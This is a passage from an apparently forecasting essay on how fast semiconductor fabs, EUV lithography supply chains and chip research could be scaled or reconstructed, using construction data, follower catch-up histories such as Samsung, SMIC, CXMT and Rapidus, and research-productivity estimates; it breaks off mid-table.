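One large Intel fab has about 37,000 square metres of cleanroom, according to *Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay on the chip industry's weak points. Such fabs can have more than 60 km of pipes for ultrapure water and 5 km of rail for moving wafers. VerWey (2021), in *No Permits, No Fabs*, cites estimates that a modern fab uses about 19 million litres of water a day and that a leading-edge one can use as much electricity as 50,000 homes. The building accounts for 20 to 40 percent of the investment. Machines account for most of the rest, and a single EUV machine fills 40 freight containers.

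A new fab cost about $1.5 billion in 1998 and $5 billion in 2010, and by 2017 the estimate for TSMC's next one was $20 billion. Without adjusting for inflation, the cost rose 13-fold in 19 years, doubling about every five years. The fabs differ in size, so the trend is rough. *Slowing Moore's Law* gives a cost of more than $32 billion for the "1 nm" node that TSMC plans for 2028.

### Construction times by country

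VerWey compared 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020. The table gives the average number of days from the start of construction to the start of production, not counting time spent on permits and other preparation.

| Region | 1990–2020 | 2010–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 584 | — |
| South Korea | 620 | — |
| Taiwan | 654 | 642 |
| Europe and Middle East | 690 | — |
| China | 701 | 675 |
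| Americas | 736 | 918 (United States only) |
| Southeast Asia | 781 | — |
| All regions | 682 | — |

American fabs took 665 days to build in the 1990s, so construction there later took 38 percent longer. Size seems to affect construction time less than location does. China's 32 largest fabs, which can each start at least 100,000 wafers a month, took 655 days on average, slightly less than Chinese fabs in general. Bigger fabs cost more, but builders can evidently do much of the extra work in parallel, so construction takes hardly any longer.

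Slow permitting is one reason fabs take longer to build in some countries than in others. The engineering company Exyte estimates that a fab takes 19 months to build in Taiwan and 38 in the United States, according to Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*. Exyte attributes the difference to slow American permits and to American crews not building around the clock. CSIS's *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction* cites a finding by presidential advisers that permits for larger fabs can take 12 to 18 months.

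Epoch AI estimates that a new cutting-edge fab takes four to five years in total, including permits. A major upgrade of an existing fab still takes about two years. ASML's machines take 12 to 18 months to arrive, and engineers then have to install them and raise the yield.

### ASML's output and the wait for mirrors

ASML recorded sales of 48 EUV machines in 2025, four of them with the high aperture, and 44 in 2024, according to its *Financial performance*. In July 2026, ASML (2026) put its capacity for standard EUV machines at about 65 for the year. It planned to add 30 percent for 2027 and was looking into another 30 percent for 2028, which would raise capacity to about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028. By October it no longer expected this to be enough, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026).

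Until recently, ASML took about 22 weeks to build and test each EUV machine, and it wants to cut this to 15 or 16, according to The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*. If ASML makes 65 machines a year and each takes 22 weeks, about 27 are in the cleanrooms at any time. If each took 15.5 weeks, the same space could produce about 92 a year, more than ASML plans for 2027. Part of the saving comes from dropping tests that ASML thinks it doesn't need. AI could probably find more tests to drop, since this mostly involves analysing which tests catch faults.

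Faster assembly helps only if the parts arrive, and ASML has 5,100 suppliers, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. The newsletter writer Winston notes that each of the hardest parts has only one qualified supplier. For the optics, that supplier is Zeiss. ASML says Zeiss' capacity limits how many machines ASML can make, according to Tom's Hardware's *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output* (2026).

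Expanding the factories that make EUV machines and their mirrors can take longer than building a fab to use the machines. The mirrors take months to produce, and according to van Gerven's *Zeiss dismisses bottleneck concerns* (2026), production is hard to scale up. Zeiss fell behind demand when chipmakers first ordered EUV machines in quantity, and again during the pandemic. It now says it can keep up, but it has to plan expansions years ahead. It broke ground on an expansion of its main site in May 2022, and the first staff moved into offices there four years later (Zeiss, 2026). The production buildings will follow in stages. ASML began its own expansion in Eindhoven in September 2026 and expects to finish the first phase in 2029, according to CNA's *Chip tool giant ASML nudges up outlook as AI-driven demand outruns supply* (2026).

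Improving the machines is quicker. ASML's next standard model will print 260 wafers an hour instead of 230, so 65 of them will do the work of about 73 current ones. The company also sells upgrades for machines that customers already own.

### From raw glass to a finished mirror

EUV mirrors absorb about a third of the light that hits them, which heats them. If the glass expanded, the mirror would lose its shape. In the 1960s, the American glassmaker Corning invented a glass for telescopes that barely expands when heated, and it now sells this glass for EUV lithography. A metre of it changes length by no more than about 30 nm per degree near room temperature, compared with 520 nm for pure silica glass, according to VanBrocklin, Navan and Edwards in *Corning*.

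The table lists the steps in making such a mirror, from raw materials to finished optics. The glassmaking steps are those Corning uses for telescope mirrors, and Zeiss may buy a different glass. The later steps come mainly from *ZEISS EUV Optics* (Bihr, Gräupner and colleagues, 2022).

| Step | What happens | What has to exist first |
|---|---|---|
| Purifying | A chemical plant makes pure compounds of silicon and titanium | Instruments that detect traces of contaminants |
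| Forming | Burners at about 1,700 °C turn the vapours into tiny molten drops, which fuse into a disc 1.5 m wide and 15 cm thick | Steady gas supplies and a rotating furnace |
| Annealing | An oven relieves the stress in the glass | Precise temperature control |
| Inspection | Ultrasound shows how much each part of the disc will expand, and a microscope finds flaws over about 0.12 mm | Accurate timers and thickness gauges |
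| Grinding and polishing | Machines shape the surface, guided by repeated measurements | Computers and instruments that measure with light waves |
| Ion-beam figuring | A beam of charged atoms removes the last bumps | Vacuum pumps and ion sources |
| Coating | A machine deposits more than 100 layers of silicon and molybdenum | Vacuum deposition, and EUV light to test the reflectivity |
| Assembly | Technicians mount the mirrors in a system of about 20,000 parts | Position sensors and fine motors |

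Kaiser (2019), of Zeiss, explains that the company polishes a mirror by repeatedly measuring its surface, calculating where it is too high and removing some material. If a finished mirror were as large as Germany, its biggest bump would be 0.1 mm high.

Zeiss had no instrument accurate enough to measure its high-aperture mirrors. It and ASML had to develop one, a vacuum chamber measuring 5 by 10 metres, with more than 100,000 parts and weighing over 150 tons. An AI in the reconstruction case would face the same problem with its first good mirror. It could build the furnaces, polishers, coating machines and measuring chamber at the same time, so whichever took longest would determine when mirror production could start. Each piece of glass would still have to go through the production steps one after another.

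### The other supply chains

Every other part of a fab depends on a similar chain. To make wafers, a plant has to turn quartz into crude silicon, convert it to a gas to purify it, turn it back into a solid, then melt it and pull out a single crystal. Process gases need their own purification plants, and pipes that don't contaminate them. Resist makers need filters that catch nearly every speck, and chemists who can produce special polymers. Vacuum pumps need precisely machined rotors and bearings. The stage, the moving table that carries the wafer through a lithography machine, needs motors and sensors that position it to within nanometres.

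All these machines need computers, and computers need chips. The computers the AI already runs on could control the first machines. The sensors and motors would still need simple electronics, which an early fab could make.

How much the AI has to build depends on which existing suppliers it can use. If only the chipmaking machines are missing, and today's glassworks, pump makers and chemical plants remain, the supply chain for the mirrors starts with an order to Corning. If the AI has to replace the suppliers too, it may need new mines and refineries. VerWey notes that the United States would need these even to produce many of the materials domestically, and that opening them would require extensive permits.

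### Which stages could be skipped

The earliest fabs used contact printing, which pressed the mask directly against the resist and damaged both. The method was useful when lenses were not good enough to project a fine pattern, so an AI that could make good lenses from the start would have no reason to perfect contact printing.

The AI can skip a product generation, such as the 45 nm node, by never bringing it to volume production. But to skip a tool, it has to do without what the tool does or find another way to do it.

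Skipping products could save a lot of time. There were about seven nodes between the 130 nm node of 2001 and the 7 nm node. If each took six learning cycles of 80 days, as in the earlier estimates, their wafer runs would take 3,360 days, or about nine years, if done one after another. The real saving would be smaller because engineers used those nodes to learn about strained silicon, metal gates and FinFETs. An AI that went straight to 7 nm would have to solve all these problems in one process, which would probably take many more than six cycles.

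Measuring instruments and control computers are much harder to skip, since Zeiss' polishing loop cannot work without them. But the computers don't have to be modern. American laboratories had a complete EUV prototype in 2001, so computers of that time were good enough to run one, though perhaps not to mass-produce chips with it. An AI that had to make its own control chips could stop improving them at roughly that level and put its effort into EUV.

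Fabs with EUV machines still use older immersion machines for patterns that don't need EUV. In 2026, ASML had the capacity to build about 130 immersion machines, twice as many as standard EUV machines, and planned to expand both at the same rate. An AI could print everything with EUV, but it would then need more EUV machines, which are the hardest to make.

### How fast robots could multiply

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, Epoch AI, April 2026) estimates that companies made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Output was doubling every six months, but the trend is weak evidence about future growth because it started from such a small base. The robotic arm industry is mature and makes 570,000 arms a year, and its output doubles only about every eight years.

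The scarcest parts are precision reducers, gearboxes that let a small motor move a heavy limb. The world makes about 3 million of one common type a year, and a typical humanoid needs six, so current supply is enough for at most 500,000 humanoids a year. Reducers are far easier to make than chips, since their tolerances are in micrometres and they need no cleanroom. New robot factories take at least six to nine months to build in China and usually more than two years in the West.

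Denain and Rivière consider a scenario in which robots become able to do most manual work and demand surges at the end of 2027. They think production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 would then be clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million plausible. They assume that people run the expansion, and they mostly leave out robots that build other robots.

Forethought argues that this feedback loop has a longer delay than AI improving its own software, partly because a complex factory takes longer to build than an AI takes to train. American manufacturing produces goods worth about half its physical capital each year, so if all of this went into new capital, the stock would double in about two years. Forethought thinks abundant AI labour could cut the doubling time to a year or less, though elsewhere it gives a more cautious "few years". It expects the doublings to speed up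 as robots improve.

The number of robots may not matter much for building fabs. Intel expected its Fab 42 in Arizona to take about 10.5 million hours of work. If a robot worked as fast as a person for 8,000 hours a year, 1,300 robots could do this in a year, and the 16,000 humanoids of 2025 would be enough for 12 such fabs. The problem is that most of today's humanoids lack the skill to do much useful work. The delay that Forethought describes would matter more if the AI also had to rebuild mines, chemical plants and machine factories.

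### What robots would speed up

Robots could work through the night on American building sites and do the work of experienced builders, who are scarce there according to McKinsey's *Semiconductor fabs*. Before then, AI could partly make up for the shortage by giving less experienced workers step-by-step instructions. Cutting American construction time from 918 days to Taiwan's 642 would be a compression factor of 1.4, and Taiwan achieved that time without robots. Robots could also assemble lithography machines and run extra polishing lines.

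Extra production lines raise output more than they shorten the wait for any one mirror. If a factory has 300 mirrors in progress and each takes six months, it finishes 600 a year. Doubling the lines would raise that to 1,200, but the first mirror would still take six months. To shorten that time, the AI would need to remove errors in fewer rounds of polishing or measure the mirrors faster. Robots would not speed up permits either, though a government could if it wanted the fab badly enough.

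In the continuation case, even if permits came immediately and robots put up the building within a few months, the fab would still need its lithography machines. At present delivery times, the fab would take about two years, the same as an upgrade, instead of four to five. That is a compression factor of 2 to 2.5, and going further would require ASML and Zeiss to deliver faster. Lead times can sometimes shrink a great deal. Epoch AI gives the example of xAI, which built a data centre in 122 days when one to two years is typical. But xAI could buy its chips from an existing supplier, while a new mirror factory has to make its mirrors itself, starting with the glass.

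## How fast countries and companies have caught up

In 1983, Samsung's memory chip was about four years behind the market. By 1992, Samsung had the most advanced one in the world. It could buy its machines from the same suppliers as its competitors. China cannot buy EUV machines, and its leading processor maker, SMIC, has recently taken more than twice as long as TSMC to make the same progress. Followers like these already know that what they are attempting can work, so their histories are useful evidence on the reconstruction case.

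A follower that starts g years behind the leader and draws level after t years has repeated g + t years of the leader's progress, because the leader did not stand still. The compression factor is therefore

(g + t) / t

For example, a follower that closes a four-year gap in eight years makes 12 years of progress in that time, a factor of 12 / 8 = 1.5. A follower that always stays four years behind has a factor of 1.

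### Japan, South Korea and Taiwan

Japan's very-large-scale integration programme ran from 1976 to 1980 and brought together five rival companies, Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba. It cost about ¥70 billion, and the government paid roughly 40 percent. About 100 researchers worked in a joint laboratory, and the companies did the rest of the work in their own laboratories. The programme also had Nikon and Canon develop lithography machines, which gave Japan its own suppliers. By the early 1980s, Japanese companies were selling most of the world's 64-kilobit memory chips. How far behind they had started is debatable. If they closed a two-year gap in four years, they made six years of progress in four, a factor of 1.5.

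Samsung announced in 1983 that it would make such chips. It licensed a design from the American company Micron, hired Korean engineers who had worked at American chipmakers, and had a working 64-kilobit chip by the end of the year, about four years after other companies had started selling them. In 1992 Samsung was the first to develop a 64-megabit chip, which stores a thousand times as much. It had made about 13 years of progress in nine, a factor of (4 + 9) / 9 ≈ 1.4. The chip business lost money for several of those years, and the rest of the Samsung group covered the losses.

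Taiwan also started with a licence. In 1976 a government research institute bought an already outdated chip process from the American electronics company RCA, which trained about 40 of the institute's engineers. The institute had a pilot factory running by the end of 1977. TSMC grew out of the institute in 1987, with money and technology from the Dutch company Philips, and overtook Intel only around 2018. Even if Taiwan started ten years behind, it covered 52 years of progress in 42 years, a factor of only about 1.2. TSMC earned good money from older processes for much of that time, so Taiwan probably needed less than 42 years to catch up.

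Samsung's first chip took less than a year, and Taiwan's pilot factory took less than two. Reaching the leading edge took longer, 9 years for Samsung and 42 for Taiwan, because a licence covers one process and the buyer still has to learn how to develop the next.

### Soviet and East German copies

From the late 1960s, the Soviet Union based much of its computer industry on copies of Western computers and chips, including Intel's 8080 processor. Spies and middlemen could supply designs, sample chips and some machines, but Western export controls made it hard to buy machines in quantity or have them serviced. Copying also causes a delay, because engineers can start only once the original is on sale. If they need five years, the original's maker will have released another generation or two by then. Soviet factories never closed the gap, so their factor was at most about 1.

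East Germany was only a few years behind the leading chipmakers when it produced samples of a one-megabit memory chip, but it never mass-produced the chip. The optics company Carl Zeiss Jena presented it to the country's leader, Erich Honecker, in September 1988, about two years after Toshiba had begun mass-producing such chips. The government had invested billions of marks, and the country had an unusual advantage in lithography because Zeiss Jena was the eastern half of the company whose western half now makes ASML's mirrors. The chip had still not reached volume production when East Germany ceased to exist in 1990.

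### Rapidus

When Rapidus started in 2022, Japan's most advanced processors came from 40 nm processes, which TSMC had first used in 2008. Rapidus is trying to skip every generation in between and go straight to 2 nm with technology from IBM. It sent about 150 engineers to IBM's American facilities for training, according to The Japan News' *Rapidus' 2nm Chip Mass Production 'Progressing as Expected'* (2025), and about ten IBM engineers work at its fab in Hokkaido. It bought its machines, including those for EUV.

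| Date | Milestone |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Construction of the fab begins |
| December 2024 | First EUV machine installed |
| April 2025 | First successful EUV exposures |
| July 2025 | Working transistors |
| Summer 2026 | Target date for working memory cells, missed |
| By March 2028 | First products due |
| Year to March 2029, or later | More demanding chips due |

Bloomberg reported the missed target, and Tom's Hardware summarises its report in *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node*. Chipmakers test new processes on SRAM, the fast memory inside a processor, because its many identical cells make defects easy to find. Bloomberg's sources also described contamination in the cleanroom. It is unclear whether single cells fail or only large blocks of them. The delay so far is not alarming by historical standards, since Intel needed two and a half years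 to get from research transistors with its new gates to a large working memory chip.

In December 2026 Rapidus also postponed production of some of its chips. CNA's *Japan's Rapidus delays production start for some cutting-edge chips* reports that potential customers now want more demanding specifications. The delayed chips include those for AI, which would probably have brought the largest orders, according to ANSA's *Giappone, Rapidus rinvia la produzione di massa dei chip AI al 2028* (2026).

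If Rapidus delivers its first chips by March 2028, it will have gone from TSMC's 2008 level to TSMC's late-2025 level in less than six years. TSMC took 17 years, so Rapidus will have moved about three times as fast, the highest ratio of any follower here. Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus secures $1.7 billion from Japan's government and private investors* puts the total funding needed at about ¥4 trillion (roughly $26 billion) for a fab that would start at 6,000 wafers a month and grow to 25,000 within a year.

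### What China has in production

China comes closest to the reconstruction case, but its companies are at very different stages, and the news often mixes them up.

| Chinese technology | Stage in late 2026 | Still to come |
|---|---|---|
| SMIC's N+3 process for processors | In phones on sale | Good yields on large chips |
| CXMT's fifth-generation memory | Mass production, according to the company | Published yields |
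| CXMT's 4F² memory | Engineering samples passed their tests | Customers' approval, mass production |
| Immersion lithography machines | About five planned for 2026, for testing | Production wafers |
| EUV light source from a start-up | Prototype | Enough power and endurance |
| Complete EUV machine | Prototype that produces EUV light | A working chip |

Announcements in this field have a poor record. In March 2025, Chinese media reported that Huawei would begin trial production with EUV that year and mass production in 2026, but no primary source confirmed it. Ahn Jin-ho, a Korean EUV specialist, recalls an earlier Chinese announcement of a 193 nm lithography machine but has not yet heard of it being used in mass production (Jo 2026, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*).

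### SMIC's processors

SMIC makes its advanced chips with ASML immersion machines, which it could buy before export controls tightened. By mid-2022 it was shipping 7 nm chips, four years after TSMC. The second version of its 7 nm process is said to be a close copy of TSMC's, according to heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*. SMIC also had people who had done similar work, because its chief executive, Liang Mong Song, had come from TSMC and Samsung and brought engineers with him.

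SMIC has progressed more slowly since. Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart a Huawei phone processor made with SMIC's third version, N+3, and measured about 113 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly more than the 108 million of N6, TSMC's improved 7 nm process (*Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*). But TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* finds N+3 significantly behind TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes. TSMC took two years to go from 7 nm to 5 nm, from 2018 to 2020. SMIC had not made the same step in the four years to mid-2026, so its factor for that step is below 0.5.

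The size of the latest improvement is consistent with this. SMIC made its standard circuit blocks 9.5 percent smaller in each direction between the second version, which appeared in 2023, and N+3, about two years later. That raised density by about 22 percent (1 / 0.905² ≈ 1.22). At that rate, density would take about seven years to double.

One reason is that nobody has mass-produced 5 nm chips with immersion machines alone, so SMIC now has to find its own solutions rather than follow earlier examples, as in the continuation case. On N+3 the closest wires are 32.5 nm apart, which requires quadruple patterning, while TSMC's N6 needs only double patterning. Every extra exposure and etch adds cost and another chance of misalignment. Ahmad and Wagner think SMIC could still reach the density of TSMC's 5 nm process without EUV, but that doing so would be harder than the last step and would probably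 take longer.

Density also leaves out performance and power use. The small, low-power cores in Apple's phone chips do 20 percent more work than Huawei's fastest core and use 1 watt instead of 4.5. This is partly because TSMC makes them with a newer process and partly because Apple's design is better.

Large chips are harder still to make. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) predicts low yields if SMIC makes them with its N+3 process. SMIC doesn't publish its defect rate, but if it were 0.5 serious defects per square centimetre, a figure chosen only for illustration, half of all chips the size of Huawei's phone processor (1.4 cm²) would work, compared with only 2 percent of 8 cm² AI chips.

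Huawei is stacking logic circuits on top of one another, a method it calls LogicFolding. According to *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026), a Russian news report, a phone launched in October 2026 already uses the method, and Huawei expects to match the density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031. That density counts the transistors in every layer of the stack. Ahmad and Wagner calculate that Huawei's target is 295 million transistors per square millimetre, and that a stacked AMD chip from 2026 has about 460 million when counted the same way.

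### CXMT's memory chips

China is much closer to the leading edge in memory. CXMT, which started in 2016, announced on 20 September 2026 that its fifth-generation process was in mass production. A CXMT executive calls the process equal to the most advanced in mass production anywhere, according to The Business Times' *China's CXMT says new memory chip platform enters mass production*. The process uses quadruple patterning instead of EUV and fits at least 50 percent more chips on a wafer than the fourth generation did. That figure counts chips before testing, including any that don't work.

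The advance CXMT announced in October changes the shape of the memory cell. If F is the width of the narrowest line a process can print, an ordinary cell covers 6F². Standing the cell's transistor upright reduces this to 4F², so 50 percent more cells fit in the same space. Because this gain doesn't come from finer printing, it is probably attractive to a company without EUV machines.

CXMT had validated engineering samples but still needed customers to approve them before mass production, according to a company statement reported in Global Times' *CXMT completes engineering sample validation for sixth-generation DRAM technology platform*. CXMT plans to launch server memory with the new cells by the end of 2026. Samsung may start producing its own version in 2028, and SK hynix has given no date, according to The Korea Times' *CXMT's new DRAM tech to test Korean memory makers' dominance* (2026).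 Industry officials cited in that article point out that nobody has confirmed CXMT's yields or shipments.

If the chips arrive on time, CXMT will have gone from nothing to an industry first in ten years, close to Samsung's nine. The company says it has worked on the 4F² cell since it began, so even this quick follower needed about a decade to develop a new transistor shape. CXMT has also had plenty of money. It spent 11 billion yuan ($1.7 billion) on research and development in the first nine months of 2026, and Asianet Newsable's *Micron, SK Hynix Stocks Slip Overnight* puts its July share sale at $8.6 billion.

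### Building lithography machines

China has been trying to make its own advanced lithography machines since 2002, when the state-backed company SMEE began work on one that uses 193 nm light. SMEE had a prototype by 2011 but has sold hardly any machines. According to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, this is hard to fix because a machine improves when engineers run real wafers on it and report the faults. Fabs that can buy from ASML get higher yields and more wafers an hour by doing so, which has left SMEE's machines without the production use that helped improve ASML's.

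Export controls have changed that. In July 2026 Reuters reported that a state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, had begun producing immersion machines with teams from SMEE and Yuliangsheng, a start-up linked to Huawei. Potkin, in *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says*, reports that the machines need more testing and that about five are planned for 2026 and 20 for 2027. ASML can make about 130 a year. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026), the Chinese design resembles a model that ASML introduced in 2008, and late deliveries of Japanese parts limit 2026 output to five.

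ASML took 13 years to get from its first deep-ultraviolet machine in 1991 to its first immersion machine in 2004. The Chinese effort took 24 years if it began with SMEE in 2002, about half ASML's pace, or four years if it began with Yuliangsheng in 2022, about three times ASML's pace. Neither comparison is quite fair, because demand for SMEE's machines was weak for most of its history, and Yuliangsheng could draw on earlier Chinese work and on ASML machines already in the country.

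China has advanced faster in other kinds of equipment than in lithography. Chinese fabs bought 35 percent of their machines from domestic companies in 2025, up from about 10 percent three years earlier. The share was above 40 percent for etching and deposition but only 18 percent for lithography, and those lithography machines were mostly for older chips and packaging. Fabs adding capacity must now buy at least half of the new equipment from Chinese companies, so those companies will gain more experience regardless of how good their machines are.

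### The EUV prototype

Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* reported in December 2025, based on anonymous sources, that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year. The machine filled nearly a whole factory floor and produced EUV light, but had not made any working chips. The government wants chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

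The project has had a lot of help that an AI in the reconstruction case would lack. Former ASML engineers built the machine. China had been recruiting such experts since 2019 with signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). The project salvages parts from old ASML machines, buys other parts second-hand, and uses components from Nikon and Canon. Thousands of engineers at Huawei and other organisations work on it.

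China took six years to get from the start of the recruitment drive to the prototype. ASML took nine, from 1997 to 2006, so China was faster by a factor of 1.5 at this stage. But AI Futures Project also considers 2015 and 2021 as starting dates for China's effort, which would change the factor to 0.9 or 2.3.

ASML is again the best yardstick for the time from prototype to volume production. AI Futures Project considers the Chinese machine comparable to the ones ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008. TSMC began making 5 nm chips with EUV in 2020, 12 to 14 years later. The table shows what different dates for the same milestone in China would mean.

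| EUV volume production at 5 nm in China | Years since the prototype | Compression factor |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 5 | 2.4–2.8 |
| 2033 | 8 | 1.5–1.8 |
| 2036 | 11 | 1.1–1.3 |
| 2039 | 14 | 0.9–1.0 |

The project's target of 2028 or 2030 is for working chips, which usually come years before volume production. Even the insiders are therefore not predicting the first row. Analysts at the bank UBS think China is unlikely to develop EUV machines within a decade, according to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). If they are right, the factor will be at most about 1.3. AI Futures Project gets 2037 to 2039 by counting from the prototype and 2038 to 2044 by counting from the start of the Chinese effort. Both ranges add the time the original work took to a Chinese date, so they assume a factor of 1. The post offers them as a starting point to adjust.

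News about light sources fits the later dates better. In the autumn of 2026, the start-up Langdao Silex showed a prototype that produces over 15 W of EUV power and can run for more than 100 hours, according to *Китай впервые показал прототип собственного источника EUV-излучения для передовой литографии* (2026). ASML held 10 W steady in 2010–11 and needed about five more years to reach 210 W. A group in Harbin has reached around 100 W with a different method. ASML's production machines now have about 600 W, according to Tom's Hardware. The comparison is rough because these figures may describe power at different points in the machine.

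### Unwritten skill

Knowing which approach works saves time. ASML tried xenon as the fuel for its EUV light source before it settled on tin, and China could start with tin. Jeff Koch, a former ASML engineer, told Reuters that China isn't starting from zero because commercial EUV already exists, and that only the timing is in doubt.

But almost every successful follower also hired experienced engineers or had its own trained by other companies. RCA trained Taiwan's engineers, Samsung hired Koreans from American companies, SMIC hired Liang and his team, and Rapidus sent its staff to IBM. Reuters' sources said that copying ASML's machines would have been nearly impossible without former ASML employees. In a 2021 survey that AI Futures Project cites, seven chip experts rated skilled people as the most important thing China lacked for making equipment. They gave this about as much weight as investment,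 blueprints and existing chipmaking machines to examine combined.

Much of what such people know has never been written down, for example how to tell whether the lithography machine or another step spoiled a wafer. The Shenzhen project is trying to create a record by having about 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble lithography machine components while a camera films each desk. Those who succeed get a bonus.

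An AI in the reconstruction case would have nobody to hire, so it would have to learn these skills by practice. But once one copy had learned something, all the others could know it too. The Chinese project has given up much of that advantage by isolating its teams for secrecy, so they don't know what the other teams are working on.

### Missing suppliers and bought machines

Even a skilled team can be held back by a part it cannot get. The Chinese prototype lags behind ASML's machines mainly because its builders cannot get optics like those from Zeiss, which makes EUV optics only for ASML. Resists could be the next obstacle. Chinese companies supply less than 1 percent of the resists the country uses even in older 248 and 193 nm machines, and they have barely begun research on EUV resists. If resist development falls behind, a finished Chinese EUV machine might still depend on resist from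 Japan.

Most followers avoided this problem by buying what they could not make, and their factors would have been lower otherwise. Rapidus, for example, bought its EUV machines, which had taken 22 years to develop, from the founding of EUV LLC in 1997 to the first volume production in 2019. If Rapidus had needed to develop its own, even working twice as fast, it would have taken 11 years before it could print a wafer with them. Its factor would then have been about 1.5 instead of 3, even if everything else had been ready by that time.

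## Research effort, diminishing returns and the room left

Keeping chips on Moore's two-year schedule took about 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. A follower can avoid some of this work by copying what others have done, but an AI in the continuation case could not. Research effort doubled only about four times in those years, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled more than 21 times. Similar data can therefore support pessimism or optimism about what extra research by AI could achieve, depending on whether one focuses on the rise in effort or the larger rise in transistors.

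### How much research a doubling takes

The 18-fold figure comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. The four economists compared research with progress in chips, farming, medicine and the economy as a whole, using this definition:

research productivity = growth rate / number of researchers

For chips, Bloom and colleagues assumed a constant growth rate of 35 percent a year, which doubles the number of transistors every two years if it compounds continuously. To estimate the number of researchers, they added up the research spending of 30 chipmakers and 11 equipment makers and divided the total by the average income of male graduates in the United States. This gives the number of researchers the money could have hired, although companies also spent some of it on wafers and machines.

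Research effort rose 18-fold while the growth rate stayed the same, so research productivity fell to an eighteenth of its 1971 level, halving about every ten years.

The measured rise in research effort depends on how one treats companies that also make other things. If each company's spending counts only in proportion to its share of semiconductor patents, effort rose 8-fold. A broader measure gives a 26-fold rise. Intel's effort alone rose 347-fold, but Intel did only 0.4 percent of the industry's research in 1971, so this mostly reflects the company's own growth.

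Higher salaries explain little of the decline. The blog post *Eroom's law strikes again* attributes most of it to diminishing returns in an already very sophisticated technology. Bloom and colleagues also suggest that companies may be spending more on defending their markets, and that cuts in basic research may have contributed. An AI project would not necessarily have either problem.

### Five doublings for one

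The number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years for 43 years, which makes 21.5 doublings. Research effort rose 18-fold, or 4.2 doublings, so transistor counts doubled about five times for each doubling of effort. The ratio is about 7 with the narrow measure of effort and 4.6 with the broad one.

Bloom and colleagues describe the same relationship with an equation:

growth rate = α × researchers / A^β

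Here A is the level of technology, α is a constant and β measures how quickly further progress gets harder. To keep growth steady, the number of researchers must grow β times as fast as A. For chips, β = 6.8 / 35 ≈ 0.2, so each doubling is about 15 percent harder than the one before (2^0.2 ≈ 1.15). For the productivity of the whole American economy, β is 3.4, so each doubling is more than ten times as hard as the last.

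Among their cases, only cotton has a lower β than chips, and only in one of its two estimates. Research productivity in chips fell so fast because the industry went through so many doublings, and each one made the next slightly harder. The equation implies that if effort had stayed at its 1971 level, the number of transistors would still have doubled about ten times by 2014.

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) states that, historically, each doubling of hardware research has led to about five doublings of computing per dollar. Forethought uses this figure to judge whether better chips would in turn speed up AI progress.

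The figure probably comes from Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), which uses Bloom and colleagues' spending data. Davidson adjusted the data for inflation instead of wages, extended them beyond 2015 and counted all research to date instead of each year's. He then divided the growth rate of computing per dollar by that of cumulative research.

| Period | Doublings per doubling of research | Growth in computing per dollar, per year | Growth in cumulative research, per year |
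|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2008 | 7.1 | 61% | 8.5% |
| 2008–2018 | 4.3 | 23% | 5.4% |
| 2006–2022, graphics processors only | 5.2 | 28% | 5.4% |

When research grows at a steady rate, the annual and cumulative amounts double at the same pace, so Davidson's ratio should be roughly 1/β. A β of 0.2 gives a ratio of 5, and the two works agree. Bloom and colleagues ask how much more research it takes to keep up the same pace of progress, while Davidson asks how much progress more research produces.

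### Better chips and better chipmaking

Neither ratio measures chipmaking progress alone, because larger chips also hold more transistors, and better designs and numbers with fewer bits also raise computing per dollar. The table applies Davidson's growth rates for research to other measures of progress from earlier in this history.

| Measure of progress | Time to double | Time for cumulative research to double | Doublings per doubling of research |
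|---|---|---|---|
| Computing per dollar, graphics processors | 2.5 years | 13 years | 5.2 |
| Density, from the Intel 4004 to Blackwell | 2.7 years | 9 years | 3.3 |
| Density over the next ten years, as Kressel's sources expect | 10 years | 13 years | 1.3 |
| Transistors per dollar since about 2012 | hardly rising | 13 years | close to 0 |

The ratio of five is therefore much too high for an AI that has to improve the manufacturing process from here. The figure of 1.3 depends on a forecast and assumes that research keeps growing at its 2008–2018 pace, but recent chips also suggest a slowdown. NVIDIA's H100, from 2022, has about 98 million transistors per square millimetre, and Blackwell, from two years later, has about 130 million. At that rate, density doubles about every five years, though the two chips use closely related processes.

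Costs used to fall much faster. The number of bits on a memory chip quadrupled every three years. If each new chip was 1.37 times as large as the last, silicon cost per bit fell to 1.37 / 4 = 0.34 of its former level in that time, or by about 30 percent a year. This matches a rate the National Academies gave in 2004. In the 1970s and 1980s the decline was faster, about 37 percent a year, because processing a wafer also got cheaper, whereas today it gets more expensive.

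### More researchers and faster researchers

Davidson's ratio gives implausible results for a sudden jump in research. If research has been growing by 5 percent a year, one year's work is about a twentieth of all research to date. With ten times as many researchers, a year's work would initially equal about half of all previous research. At a ratio of 5.2, computing per dollar would double about every three months, which is less time than a 2 nm wafer takes to get through the fab.

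One reason is that researchers duplicate each other's work. Economists allow for this by raising the number of researchers to a power, λ, usually below 1. The table shows how much faster progress would be at first with ten times as many researchers.

| λ | Source | Initial speedup |
|---|---|---|
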